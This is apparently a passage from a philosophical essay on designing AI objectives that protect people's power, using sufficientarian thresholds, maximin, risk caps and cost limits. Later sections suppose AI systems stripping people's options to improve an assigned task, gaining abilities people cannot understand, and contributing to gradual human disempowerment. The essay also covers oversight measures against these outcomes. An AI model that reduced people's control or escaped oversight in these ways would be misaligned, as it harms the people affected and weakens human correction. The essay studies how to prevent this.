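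Bossert and colleagues rank distributions of lifetime well-being, whereas an AI system may measure power at every moment. Suppose that at any time one of three people must have 0 bits while the other two have 3. The system could keep the same person at 0 permanently or have the three take turns. At each moment, the two plans are equally good under every rule in this section. But if the system averages each person's power over a lifetime, the first plan gives (0, 3, 3) and the second gives (2, 2, 2). Squared shortfall and leximin then favour taking turns, but counting favours leaving one person with no control for life, because only that person's average is below the threshold.

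## What the guarantee costs when it cannot be met for everyone

A threshold limits what others must give up only if everyone can reach it, and some people can't. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the threshold is 3 bits of power. One of four people has a rare illness and only 1 bit, while the other three have 8 bits each. Research can help, but each programme takes 5 bits in total from the other three and only halves the patient's remaining shortfall.

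| Programmes funded | Patient's bits | Bits for each of the others | Cost of the latest programme per bit restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 6.33 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.67 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 3 | 20 |

A system that gives absolute priority to reducing shortfalls funds all three programmes, although the third takes 5 bits from the others to give the patient a quarter of a bit. It stops there only because a fourth would push the others below the threshold too. Maximin makes the same choice, since 2.75 bits is the highest minimum available, so in this patient's case the threshold makes the system no less extreme than maximin. A system that minimized the number of people below the threshold would avoid this loss to the others, but only by doing nothing for anyone it could not raise to the threshold.

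### From a minimum to a maximum

Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argued that cases like this are a permanent feature of the world. Sufficientarianism seems undemanding because a society that has secured the minimum can turn to other goals. According to Widerquist, that moment never comes if small benefits to people who have enough count for nothing against the needs of people who do not. He relies on three factual assumptions, for which he offers no data but which he considers uncontroversial:

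1. A society can give every healthy person enough income.
2. It cannot eliminate all the illness, disability, accidents and crime that leave people with too little, even if it spends everything it has on them.
3. Spending more on these problems will still relieve suffering and bring more people up to the threshold.

Together, they imply that there is always another case to work on and a way to make progress with it, so nothing remains for anyone to enjoy above the threshold.

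Lowering a speed limit by one mile per hour inconveniences each driver very little and prevents a few deaths and serious injuries. If slower traffic makes some people too poor, the government can compensate them, but it cannot compensate someone for a fatal accident, so the guarantee requires it to lower the limit. The same reasoning applies to each further mile per hour until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars left, or the damage to the economy pushes more people below the threshold than safer roads keep above it.

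Widerquist's argument also applies to an example Roger Crisp used to support absolute priority. Crisp thought it better to relieve the pain of a few badly off people than to give any number of rich people a chocolate each. Widerquist replies that transporting chocolate sometimes causes accidents, so a society that accepted this judgement would have to close the chocolate industry. He thinks examples involving a single choice are misleading, because a large sacrifice is many small ones added together.

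Much depends on the third assumption. If extra spending stopped helping at some point, the remaining money could go to other purposes. A government may well reach that point, because it can run out of useful ideas while it still has money. A capable AI system is less likely to, because it can search through far more plans and will nearly always find one that helps somebody slightly.

Another reply is that a society that spent everything on today's patients would have less for future patients, so even absolute priority would leave people some power above the threshold, for instance to study or invest. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, disputes the similar objection that absolute priority for extreme suffering would send all resources to a narrow range of efforts. But under absolute priority, people would keep their extra options only while these helped someone below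 the threshold.

### Four ways of demanding too much

Knight divides the complaint that absolute priority is excessive into four. In each of his examples, 100 units of whatever matters is enough.

| What absolute priority overrides | Option it rejects | Option it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | 200 for one person, 99 for another | 100 for each |
| Number of people who benefit | 200 for each of ten people, 99 for one | 100 for each of the eleven |
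| Responsibility and desert | 200 for people who work hard for others, 99 for people who waste their talents | 100 for the hard workers, 200 for the others |
| Distribution above the threshold | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 |

The complaints about size and number concern inefficiency. In the simplest case, one person's gain of a single unit justifies taking 100 from another. Crisp tries to avoid this by giving absolute priority only to nontrivial benefits. Knight replies that a minute increase in the size of a benefit would then take it from having almost no weight to outweighing everything above the threshold. Separate minimums for basic capabilities, such as those on Nussbaum's list, make the inefficiency more common, because a tiny shortfall in any one capability can justify an enormous loss elsewhere.

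The ten people who lose 100 units each could just as well be billions. Defenders of absolute priority respond that, without it, enough trivial pleasures could outweigh one person's agony. In a well-known example, someone in a television transmitter room is suffering electric shocks, and rescuers can stop the shocks only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup final. Knight shares the intuition that the rescuers should interrupt the broadcast, but suspects that the intuition comes partly from comparing an identifiable victim with an anonymous crowd.

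In Knight's own example, everyone is anonymous. An airport can repair an old terminal with no risk of serious injury, or it can build a new one. Building would probably seriously injure a handful of construction workers, but it would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings. Knight thinks it is permissible to build the new terminal.

The workers at least chose a risky job, unlike a person whom an AI system deprives of control for the convenience of others. Knight points out that defenders of absolute priority cannot appeal to this difference, since their rule ignores how people came to have too little. But a designer can take the difference into account by writing consent into the AI system's objective.

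His other two complaints concern unfairness. Absolute priority ignores what people have done, which can produce perverse results when the good is power. Suppose an AI system locks out someone who has been taking over other people's accounts, and the lockout leaves that person with less than 3 bits. Absolute priority would require the system to restore their access, however much the victims lost, as long as each victim kept 3 bits. But making basic control depend on what people deserve is also dangerous, because it gives whoever instructs the system a pretext for disempowering people they consider undeserving.

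Knight believes nobody had previously made the complaint about distribution above the threshold. In his example, one person below the threshold gains a single unit, while another person loses 100 and a third, already well off, gains 100. Designers cannot prevent this by making equality the secondary aim, because that aim applies only when the options are equally good for people below the threshold. Knight says similar complaints apply to absolute priority for whoever is worst off, so his argument gives no reason to return to maximin.

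### When nobody is certain to have enough

An AI system rarely knows in advance who will fall below the threshold. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of falling below it. On average, 8,000 people will. The actual number will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300, and the chance that it will be zero is about 1 in 10^3474. For a 99% chance of protecting everyone, the system would have to reduce each person's risk to about one in 800 billion. The system therefore can't guarantee with certainty that everyone will stay above the threshold, even when each person is very safe.

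Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds problems with all three ways that a rule of absolute priority can deal with such risks. The strictest is to give absolute priority to avoiding any risk at all. The system would then sacrifice any amount of power above the threshold to reduce one person's risk from 1 in a million to 0.999999 in a million. Since two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, its secondary aim would hardly ever affect its choice. The most lenient is to apply the priority only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the guarantee would almost never apply.

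That leaves a limit on risk, below which large enough benefits can justify an action. Huemer objects that each of two actions can then be permissible, whether or not someone also does the other, even though doing both is impermissible because their combined risk exceeds the limit. His example is people who think knowingly punishing the innocent is always wrong. If they demand certainty of guilt, courts can convict nobody, but if they accept anything less, courts will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials.

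The same thing happens when an AI system makes many decisions. If each action is allowed a one-in-a-million risk of pushing a particular person below the threshold, and the risks are independent, then 365,000 such actions together carry a 31% risk. Designers can avoid this by applying the limit to everything the system does over a period. Whether the system may take an action then depends on its other actions. If several systems affect the same person, someone also has to divide the permitted risk among them.

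*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) explains why weighing the risk against benefits cannot easily replace such a limit. If some benefit outweighs a small risk, it seems that a larger benefit should outweigh a larger risk. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) nevertheless argues that absolute priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) also gives some reason to tolerate such limits, because it proves that every theory of risky prospects has at least one of three flaws. The theory risks arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for the sake of enormous potential, passes up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. A strict risk limit has the second flaw, but avoiding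 it would mean accepting one of the others.

Absolute priority also conflicts with the usual way of programming decisions under risk, which is to score every outcome and choose the plan with the highest average score. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) proves that no score used this way can both give absolute priority to people below the threshold and count it as an improvement whenever someone gains and nobody loses.

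To see why, suppose one person's power stays at 2 bits while everyone else's rises from 4 bits to 5. The score must rise, but it must stay below the score of any outcome in which the first person has even slightly more than 2 bits. The same is true at every level of power below the threshold, so each level must have its own interval of scores, and these intervals cannot overlap. Each interval contains a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more levels of power than there are fractions, so the intervals cannot all fit on the number line.

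A score is possible if it ignores gains above the threshold. Adler and colleagues describe one that adds up people's shortfalls in each possible outcome, perhaps giving extra weight to large ones, then averages the totals. A system that only minimised this average would have no reason to help anyone who had enough. Designers can restore the secondary aim by capping the average, so that the system must keep shortfalls low but need not minimise them.

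### Three limits on risk

A designer could cap at least three quantities: each person's probability of falling below the threshold, the expected number of people below it, and their expected total shortfall in bits. Suppose the caps are one in a million, 8,000 people and 16,000 bits, respectively. The table applies them to five possible plans for a population of 8 billion, with a threshold of 3 bits. In each plan, everyone has enough power unless otherwise stated.

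| Plan | Individual probability | Expected number | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has an independent one-in-a-million chance of falling to 2.9 bits | admits | admits (8,000) | admits (800 bits) |
| Each person has an independent one-in-a-million chance of falling to 0 bits | admits | admits (8,000) | rejects (24,000 bits) |
| There is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone falls to 0 bits together | admits | admits (8,000) | rejects (24,000 bits) |
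| 5,000 chosen people have 0 bits for certain | rejects | admits (5,000) | admits (15,000 bits) |
| 100,000 chosen people have 2.9 bits for certain | rejects | rejects (100,000) | admits (10,000 bits) |

Only the cap on each person's probability of falling below the threshold stops the system from deliberately sacrificing particular people. But the cap does not account for how far below the threshold anyone falls, and it cannot be satisfied if even one person, like the patient, is certain to stay below it. Designers would need an exception for people whom the system cannot help enough.

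The cap on expected numbers avoids that difficulty, but it allows the system to concentrate the risk on a few people. Like the counting rule, it also ignores how far each person falls short. The cap on expected shortfall accounts for this, but it would still let the system take all control from 5,000 people to benefit everyone else.

The cap on expected shortfall works only if the system calculates the shortfall in each possible outcome and then takes the average. Adler and colleagues warn that calculating the shortfall from average power instead can hide deep but improbable falls.

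A more serious weakness of all three caps is that they don't depend on whether people fall below the threshold together. Separate losses affecting about 8,000 people therefore count the same as a one-in-a-million chance that all of humanity loses control at once. Billions of people could still help the victims or correct the system after the separate losses, but nobody could after a collective one. Designers could add a cap on the probability that more than a million people fall below the threshold at once. That probability is practically zero when each person faces an independent one-in-a-million risk.

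### Errors and safety margins

Even if the future were certain, the system could still be wrong about how much power people have. Suppose its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. If it estimates that someone has exactly 3 bits, there is roughly an even chance that they have less. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the system would have to aim for an estimate of 3.48 bits. If the standard deviation were 0.5 bits, it would have to aim for 5.38 bits, which is about 42 attainable goals, compared with 8 for 3 bits.

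Adding a margin for error has the same effect as raising the threshold. With a target of 3.48 bits, a system that prioritizes raising the lowest figure would choose B, where everyone has 3.1, over A = (3, 6, 8, 9), just as it would with a threshold of 3.05 bits. The margin can therefore bring back the large losses to others that the threshold was meant to prevent.

A smaller margin may not be enough when the system searches many plans. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans that would each leave someone with 2.9 bits, and its estimate for each plan has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. There is a 74% chance that at least one plan will appear to give that person 3.2 bits or more. If that plan also serves the secondary aim well, the system is likely to choose it. Designers can reduce this danger by checking the chosen plan with a separate estimate.

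Errors also make some people appear to have too little power when they have enough. If 8 billion people each had 3.2 bits, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits would make about 182 million of them appear to have less than 3. Absolute priority would require putting all of them ahead of every other use of resources.

Measuring more accurately is often more efficient than keeping a large margin. Averaging 25 independent estimates reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 bits to 0.02, and the margin needed for a one-in-a-million risk from 0.48 bits to about 0.1. Averaging only reduces random errors. If the system's model overestimates what blind people can do with a particular website, repeating the calculation will give the same wrong answer, so people also need a way to report that they have less control than the system estimates.

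### Lowering the threshold or narrowing the duty

When a guarantee can't be met for everyone, the simplest response is to lower the threshold to the highest level everyone can reach. This brings back maximin, because that level is the highest achievable minimum and only the plans that maximin ranks best meet it. In the research example, the threshold becomes 2.75 bits, and the system still funds all three programmes.

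Lowering the threshold to 2 bits would stop the spending after one programme, leaving the patient with 2 bits and each of the others with 6.33. But one person's illness would reduce everyone else's guarantee from eight goals to four. If someone were in a permanent coma and nothing could raise them above 0 bits, the threshold would have to be 0 and would protect nobody.

Designers could lower the threshold for the patient alone. This would preserve everyone else's protection, but somebody would have to decide what is feasible for the patient. Widerquist accepts that nobody has a duty to use resources where they can do no good, but his argument is about people whom extra resources would help. For them, "feasible" has to mean achievable with an acceptable amount of resources, so this option amounts to a limit on the resources used to help them.

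Another response is to limit the duty to shortfalls that the system can affect. This excuses a scheduling assistant from curing diseases, but not a system that can direct medical research, so the limit reduces the duty less for more capable systems.

A narrower duty would cover only shortfalls that a system causes. Widerquist considers a similar limit, to shortfalls that come from low income. He rejects it because sufficientarians care about people's overall welfare or capabilities. It would therefore be arbitrary, he argues, to give absolute priority to someone whose problem is poverty but not to someone whose problem is illness. He allows that followers of Rawls could defend such a limit, since the difference principle concerns only how people share the benefits of cooperation.

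Designers who want to prevent AI systems from disempowering people can defend this restriction in a similar way, because their guarantee concerns only what the systems do to people, not everything that happens to them. Under the restriction, the patient has no claim to help. People also lose protection against gradual disempowerment, as they do when the floor is the power they would have had without the system. The guarantee still needs a limit on risk. Almost everything a system does, even sending a delivery van, slightly increases someone's chance of falling below the threshold, so a system that could never add to anyone's risk could do almost nothing.

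### Finite weights and limits on cost

Knight suggests that sufficientarians treat having enough as one goal among several, with a large but finite weight. In his example of 200 and 99 units against 100 and 100, suppose each unit above the threshold is worth 1 point and each unit below it is worth 101. The equal distribution still wins, by 20,200 points to 20,199, but any weight below 100 makes the unequal one win. Widerquist also concludes that small benefits above the threshold must have some weight, and accepts that enough chocolates for the well off will then sometimes outweigh pain relief for the badly off.

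The result also depends on how the penalty grows with the shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 3.05 bits, so that the first person in A is 0.05 short, and the system maximises total power minus a penalty for shortfalls. If the penalty is the same for every missing bit, the system keeps A only if the penalty is below 272 points per bit. At that rate, it would take all 3.05 bits from someone if about 830 other people, all above the threshold, gained a bit each. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the shortfall, the designer can set it as high as 5,440 points per squared bit and still keep A, because the square of 0.05 is only 0.0025. The system would then take everything from one person only if about 50,600 others gained a bit each.

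This resembles a view Benbaji describes, in which the extra weight worse-off people get shrinks to zero as they approach the threshold. It gives far more protection against a total loss of control for the same sacrifice near the threshold. But a large enough population can still outweigh that protection.

Crisp suggests that the number of beneficiaries should matter less the better off they are. If each further person who gains one bit counts 1% less than the one before, the total gain can't exceed 100 bits, however many people benefit. A penalty of more than 100 bits for taking away someone's basic control would then protect it no matter how many others stood to gain. But if the same discount applied to losses, the system could take one bit from each of 8 billion people and count the loss as only 100 bits.

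*Weighted sufficientarianisms* (Timmer 2022) answers Knight by using several thresholds. Benefits just above and below each threshold have extra but finite weight, while benefits below the lowest threshold keep absolute priority. If the lowest threshold for power were 1 bit, the patient in the research example would already have reached it and could not take absolute priority over the others. But if research could move someone in a coma from 0 bits towards 1 without getting them there, the original problem would return. Fewer people would have an absolute claim on everyone else, but meeting that claim could reduce the others to 1 bit instead of 3.

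Limiting how much others lose for each bit restored deals with the patient more directly. Suppose the system rejects any programme that takes more than 10 bits from others for each bit it restores. It funds the first two and rejects the third, leaving the patient with 2.5 bits and the others with 4.67 each. The limit has to apply to each programme separately. Together, the three programmes restore 1.75 bits and take 15 from others, an average of about 8.6 bits lost per bit restored, so a limit on the average would allow the third as well.

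The limit does not restrict the total number of bits used. With two such patients, the first two programmes for each would use 20 bits, but the other three people together have only 15 bits above the threshold. Designers who want to leave people more than the minimum therefore also need to limit the total, so each patient may get less help when there are more patients.

If the system applied the cost limit to every decision, the limit would amount to a finite weight, and the system could take a bit of basic control from someone whenever others gained more than 10. Designers can avoid this by applying the limit only to decisions about how much to help people who are already below the threshold. The system could then refuse a rescue that exceeds the limit, but could not push anyone below the threshold for other people's benefit, except within the caps on risk. Withdrawing help that someone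 depends on would have to count as pushing them down. The rule would protect people who have enough from being sacrificed, but people who have never had enough would have a weaker claim, especially if their needs take a lot to meet.

Maximin has no level at which the patient has enough. Suppose the second programme unexpectedly produced a cure and brought the patient to 3 bits. A system with a threshold of 3 would stop there, leaving the others with 4.67 bits each. A maximin system would have to take another bit from each of them if this gave the patient a hundredth of a bit more. Adding a limit on others' losses would prevent that trade, but the system would still have to keep raising whoever had least whenever the losses were within the limit, even if that person already had 20 bits.

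## What happens to people above the threshold

A threshold limits what people must give up for the least powerful, but it does not stop an AI system from taking their power for other purposes. Suppose a system that manages a city's traffic must keep everyone at 3 bits or more, and its secondary aim is to shorten journeys. People who can go anywhere at any hour make traffic hard to predict, so journeys get slightly shorter whenever the system closes off some of their options. Starting from A = (3, 6, 8, 9), the best plan for this aim is (3, 3, 3, 3), which the threshold allows. The fourth person falls from 9 bits to 3 and loses 504 of 512 attainable goals.

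### Down to the floor

The same thing happens with any secondary aim V that improves whenever people lose power. If the system can lower each person's power freely, the plan with the highest V leaves everyone at exactly τ, however small the improvement. If the traffic score rises by 0.001 points for each bit taken, the system takes all 14 bits that the other three people have above the floor, for a gain of 0.014 points. Maximin took 13.7 bits from them to give the first person 0.1, whereas here they lose slightly more and nobody gains any power.

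Few designers would deliberately reward a system for disempowering people, but ordinary goals can do so indirectly. Keeping people's options open takes land, energy and money that the system could use for its task, and people with more options are more likely to interrupt or change the task. A user can also ask the system to disempower others, as when a manager wants staff to have less say over their hours.

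Maximin also fails to protect people above the minimum. If 3 bits is the highest minimum the system can achieve, A and (3, 3, 3, 3) tie, and a system that breaks ties by journey times picks the second. Leximin would pick A. But even plain maximin protects people better than a threshold when the system could give everyone much more power. If it could give everyone 10 bits, maximin would require that, while a threshold of 3 bits would let it hold everyone at 3. This difference grows as AI systems become more capable.

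### Gradual disempowerment

A whole society could lose control in this way without anyone intending it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI systems do most of the work, firms and governments will have less reason to care what people want. States that live on oil revenue already tend to answer less to taxpayers because they depend on them less.

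This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that do not, and states that rely on human officials and soldiers fall behind their rivals. At the rate of 0.05 bits a month used earlier, someone with 9 bits would take ten years to fall to 3, and a floor at 3 bits would not constrain the system until then.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, where they stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy, culture and government. A floor directly protects against the first but may not detect the second at all, because a person's bits can stay constant while the goals they can achieve change. Someone who loses any say over the laws they live under but gains a larger choice of holidays and films can still have 9 bits. Kulveit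 and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of making and sharing art than ever but little influence within modern states.

How the system meets the guarantee also matters. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments support citizens with the profits of AI, citizens come to depend on the state's goodwill while the state no longer depends on their taxes. An AI system that kept everyone at 3 bits by providing housing, transport and advice would have similar leverage, because people would have enough power only as long as the system kept providing these things.

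*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled, or voters reacted while their votes still counted, the decline could stop well above the floor. The traffic example doesn't depend on this assumption, because it requires only a single system with enough control over people's options.

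### Giving the system a reason to stop

The most direct remedy is to give human power a positive value in the secondary aim. If that value is fixed per bit, the system would still take power whenever each bit taken improved its task by more than that value. For example, if each bit counts as 1 point, the system leaves people's power alone when taking a bit improves its task by half a point, but reduces their power to the threshold when taking a bit improves it by 2 points.

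If the value of a further bit falls as people gain power, the system can stop lowering them before they reach the floor. Suppose a further bit is worth 10/I points to someone who has I bits, and that moving a person down a bit always improves the task by 2 points while moving them up a bit worsens it by 2. The two values are equal at 5 bits, so the system lowers the second, third and fourth people to 5 bits and raises the first to 5. If the task gains 4 points per bit instead, the values are equal at 2.5 bits, which is below the floor, so everyone ends up at 3 again. Any finite value can be outweighed in this way if the task gains enough per bit.

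Designers could add higher thresholds. A second threshold at 6 bits would keep the fourth person from falling below that level, but they would still lose 448 of their 512 goals, because each bit lost halves the number that remain. Keeping half of them would require a threshold at 8 bits. A strict threshold that high for everyone would bring back the original difficulty with maximin.

A rule against lowering anyone's present power avoids this by giving each person their own floor, but it also freezes the current distribution. And if the system updates "present power" every day, any loss it didn't cause becomes permanent. After a recession takes someone from 9 bits to 8, the system has to protect only 8, even once the economy recovers. Designers can prevent this by recording everyone's power on a fixed date, although some of those levels may later become unattainable.

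The other gap is that the rule doesn't protect people who are not yet born, because they have no present power. A system could respect the rule for everyone alive today and still let each new generation grow up with 3 bits. Within about a century, nearly everyone would be at the floor, though nobody would have lost anything the rule protected. Closing this gap requires a standard for new people, such as the typical power of adults when the system began.

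A narrower rule would let the system take power above the threshold only to give power to someone else, not to do its own task better, and only up to a set rate, such as 10 bits lost for each bit gained. This rule would forbid the traffic plan because nobody gains power. It would also forbid the move from A to B, which takes 137 bits for each bit the first person gains. It would allow a move from A to (5, 6, 8, 7), where the fourth person loses 2 bits and the first gains 2. The rule would need a small allowance for side effects. Like a limit on risk, this allowance should cover everything the system does to a person over a year.

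### The charge of indifference

Philosophers have a related complaint that sufficientarianism wrongly ignores inequality among people who have enough. Timmer quotes an example from Casal in which a hospital already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a large donation of luxuries, including delicious meals and rooms for visitors, and the administrators arbitrarily give them all to a few patients. Casal thinks this is unfair, but people who believe distribution doesn't matter once everyone has enough can't explain why.

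Some sufficientarians accept indifference to distribution above the threshold. Timmer reports that Axelsen and Nielsen find it plausible once people are free from duress, and that Philipp Kanschik thinks it is compatible with progressive taxation. Others change the theory. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) argues that a principle of sufficiency needs only two claims: that people have weighty reasons to secure enough, and that once they have enough, the reasons for providing more are different in nature. The second claim, known as the shift thesis, allows concern for distribution above the threshold.

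Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, defines the shift as "a discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight of our reasons". He describes two ways it could arise, and one is that some reasons can be fully satisfied. For example, once someone has the social conditions under which people can form beliefs freely, the reason to secure those conditions no longer supports giving them more, though other reasons may.

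The shift can also occur where one reason becomes stronger than another. In his illustration, one reason always gives an extra unit a weight of 5, while another gives it less weight the more someone has. To apply this to power, suppose the second reason's weight is 8 minus the number of bits the person has. If the larger weight applies at every level, the weight of a further bit falls steadily from 8 for someone with no bits to 5 for someone with 3, then stays at 5. The threshold is 3 bits, where the two weights are equal. Because the weight does not drop suddenly there, this avoids Casal's complaint that people drop from absolute priority to none.

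With these weights, A scores 148 and B scores 80, so the system would keep A. It would also not take bits from anyone above the threshold unless its task gained more than 5 points per bit. But the weights do not protect anyone's basic control, because taking a person from 3 bits to 0 subtracts 19.5 points, while giving one bit each to four people who already have enough adds 20.

Shields accepts that other reasons can outweigh securing enough. Nielsen objected that this betrays the conviction that having enough is paramount. Shields replied that he does not find absolute priority plausible, because it always favours tiny benefits to badly off people over huge benefits to others. An engineer can keep part of both positions by using a strict floor, which stops the system from pushing anyone below 3 bits, and a shift, which governs what the system does above that level.

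The shift thesis does not determine which principle applies above the threshold. In *Why not More Equality?*, Pierre-Etienne Vandamme calls Shields's position agnostic about inequality above the threshold rather than indifferent to it, and suggests that sufficiency could be a first principle completed by another, possibly egalitarian, one. Shields agrees that his view is only part of a theory of justice and thinks some further principle applies.

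Timmer calls a principle that governs one range of the scale a range principle, and lists utilitarian, prioritarian, egalitarian and maximin versions among the possibilities. In these hybrids, the choice of range principle matters a great deal for people above 3 bits. For example, moving from A to (3, 3, 3, 20) gives the fourth person 11 more bits and takes a total of 8 from the second and third.

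- A utilitarian principle that adds up bits picks (3, 3, 3, 20), because its total is 29 and A's is 26.
- A prioritarian principle that adds up the square roots of people's bits picks A, with a score of 10.01 against 9.67. If the fourth person could have 25 bits instead of 20, the other distribution would score 10.20 and win.
- An egalitarian principle that looks only at the gap between the most and least powerful also picks A, but it would rank (3, 3, 3, 3) above both.

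The egalitarian result shows that the usual objection to indifference does not address the danger from an optimising system. Casal objects to unfair distributions, but a city where everyone has 3 bits is equal. To stop the system from eroding people's power down to the floor, the range principle has to count power as valuable in itself, as the utilitarian and prioritarian principles do. Equality can help only when it is added to one of these principles.

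### Power over other people

Even if nobody loses any power, someone with much more than others may be able to threaten them. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes "power to", a person's ability to do things, from "power over", the ability to control someone else by affecting their interests, options, beliefs or desires. A count of attainable goals measures "power to". Lazar thinks increasing people's power to do things that harm nobody is good without qualification. He sees the difficult questions as how to avoid increasing their power to do harm and how to share new abilities fairly.

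Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the ability to bankrupt a rival counts the same as the ability to achieve any other goal. If the secondary aim is to maximise total power, the system may therefore get credit for giving someone the means to ruin others.

The potential victims' scores may hardly reflect the danger, as in the earlier example of the tenant and the landlord. Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's capabilities by averaging other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Suppose the fourth person could block all eight of the first person's goals, but would do so under only one of their own thousand possible goals. The first person then attains each goal with probability 0.999, which gives them 2.997 bits with ζ = 2, although they would have 0 if the fourth person decided to act. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's capability to influence other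 people's power.

Lazar assesses power over others by its degree (how large and robust its effects on someone can be), its scope (how much of their life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). Power can have a small effect on each person and still be large overall. In an evenly divided electorate of ten million people, a company that could change one vote in a thousand would control 10,000 votes and could decide the election. This need not measurably reduce any voter's power, so a floor on individual power would not prevent it.

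### Upper limits

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. Two of her reasons are that very rich people can turn money into political influence and that their surplus could meet other people's urgent needs. By analogy, an AI system could keep everyone's power between a floor and a ceiling. With a ceiling of 8 bits, it would reduce A to (3, 6, 8, 8), and the fourth person would lose half their attainable goals.

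However, a ceiling on bits is a crude way to prevent domination. It restricts someone who has many harmless options, but not someone whose few options include switching off a town's water. It can also be wasteful, because lowering the fourth person's power does not by itself give anyone else more. The argument from urgent needs supports moving resources to people below the threshold, so it no longer applies once nobody is below it, but the argument from political influence still does.

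Designers could instead limit what one party can do to another by applying the worst-case floor suggested by Pettit's view of freedom to one person or company at a time. A landlord could have 20 bits as long as nothing the landlord did could leave the tenants with fewer than 3. The ceiling on anyone's power would then depend on how well others are protected, so stronger courts or more competing landlords would raise it.

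This condition would not cover groups. A large enough majority can always overpower a minority, so no rule could protect everyone against every possible coalition. Designers would have to choose which groups to guard against, such as companies, agencies and organised factions. Something would also have to enforce the limits. An AI system able to stop the strongest companies from harming people would have more power over those people than any of the companies did.

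### When the system gains more than people do

An AI system may gain this kind of power even if nobody intends it. Heitzig and Potham raise the case of research findings that only the system can understand. Suppose the findings double the number of goals each person can attain, adding 1 bit, and multiply what the system can do by a thousand, adding about 10 bits. Every human score rises, so no floor on human power gives the system a reason to hold back.

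The main objection is that, although people's power rises too, they may keep the gain only if the system continues to behave well. Suppose someone with 32 certain goals gets 64, together with a 1% chance that the system will use its new abilities to block them all. Each goal now has a probability of 0.99, so with ζ = 2 the person's measured power rises from 5 bits to 5.97. That is a large improvement by this measure, even though the person could now lose everything. If many people depend on the same system, they could all lose everything at once.

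A designer could limit how much power the system gains for each bit it gives people. That would require measuring the system's own power, and counting the goals it can attain would have the same flaw as counting those a person can attain. Limiting the harm it could do to people if it turned against them would address the danger more directly, but designers would have to estimate that harm for a system whose research they may not understand.

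Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people. In this example, the system could not act on a finding until it had explained the finding well enough for people to use it. They also mention limits on the assets AI systems may own and on the decisions they may make without human oversight. Such measures give up some of AI's benefits, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. Countries that adopt them may also fall behind those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to serve mainly as stopgaps.

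### When people do not want more control

No longer adding to people's power once they reach the threshold also has an advantage, because people often want other things more. A tourist on a deep-sea submarine has very few options until it surfaces. A protester chained to a tree has deliberately given up most of theirs. Someone who spends their savings on a long journey may have fewer options afterwards than if they had stayed at home. A system that only maximised these people's power would advise against all three choices, or prevent them if it could.

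One reply is that the system should look further ahead. A few hours in a submarine barely reduce a person's power over a whole life, and savings that nobody spends achieve nothing. But a longer horizon also makes hoarding more attractive, since money saved now might be useful decades later. Designers could combine long-term power with a model of what the person wants in the short term, but the system would then need to learn people's goals, which the power measure was meant to avoid.

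A threshold leaves people more room than maximin does to make choices that reduce their own power. With a floor at 3 bits, someone with 5 can spend money in a way that leaves them with 4.5, and the system has no reason to prevent this. Maximin gives the least room to whoever has the least power, however much that is. If the least powerful person had 9 bits and everyone else had more, a maximin system would still resist any choice that took this person to 8.9.

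A threshold can still conflict with people's choices when those choices would take them below it. For example, a patient with a terminal illness may want to refuse a treatment that would keep them alive. Since death ends all their power, a system following either a strict threshold or a maximising rule would have to override the refusal, unless the rule made an exception for what people choose for themselves.

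The same exception separates two ways of falling from 9 bits to 5. A person might sell a demanding business for a quieter life and lose nothing they wanted to keep, or the system might close off options they did want to keep in order to shorten other people's journeys. A designer can therefore stop requiring the system to raise people's power once they reach the threshold, while still forbidding it from lowering their power unless they consent or someone else gains enough power in return.

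Consent protects people less when the system benefits from it. If the traffic system can take options only from those who agree, it has a reason to persuade people to agree. Designers could disregard any consent the system sought, and let people reverse their decisions later.

Even genuine consent may not prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect much of it to come from choices that benefit the people who make them. A firm that hands its decisions to AI may do better than its competitors, and a person may prefer an AI companion who is always patient. As more people make such choices, those who would rather keep human colleagues, officials and friends find it harder to do so, even though they never agreed to the change. Designers could respond by adding a separate floor, which no individual could waive, for what citizens can do together, such as replacing their government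 or shutting down an AI system.

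## Protecting the least powerful without a threshold

A threshold can make someone with 2.99 bits matter far more than someone with 3, and it gives a system no reason of its own to preserve what people have above it. Designers can avoid both problems by making each extra bit count for less the more power its recipient already has. Heitzig and Potham's present aggregate, which could also serve as a constraint on other aims, works this way:

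P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI_i)

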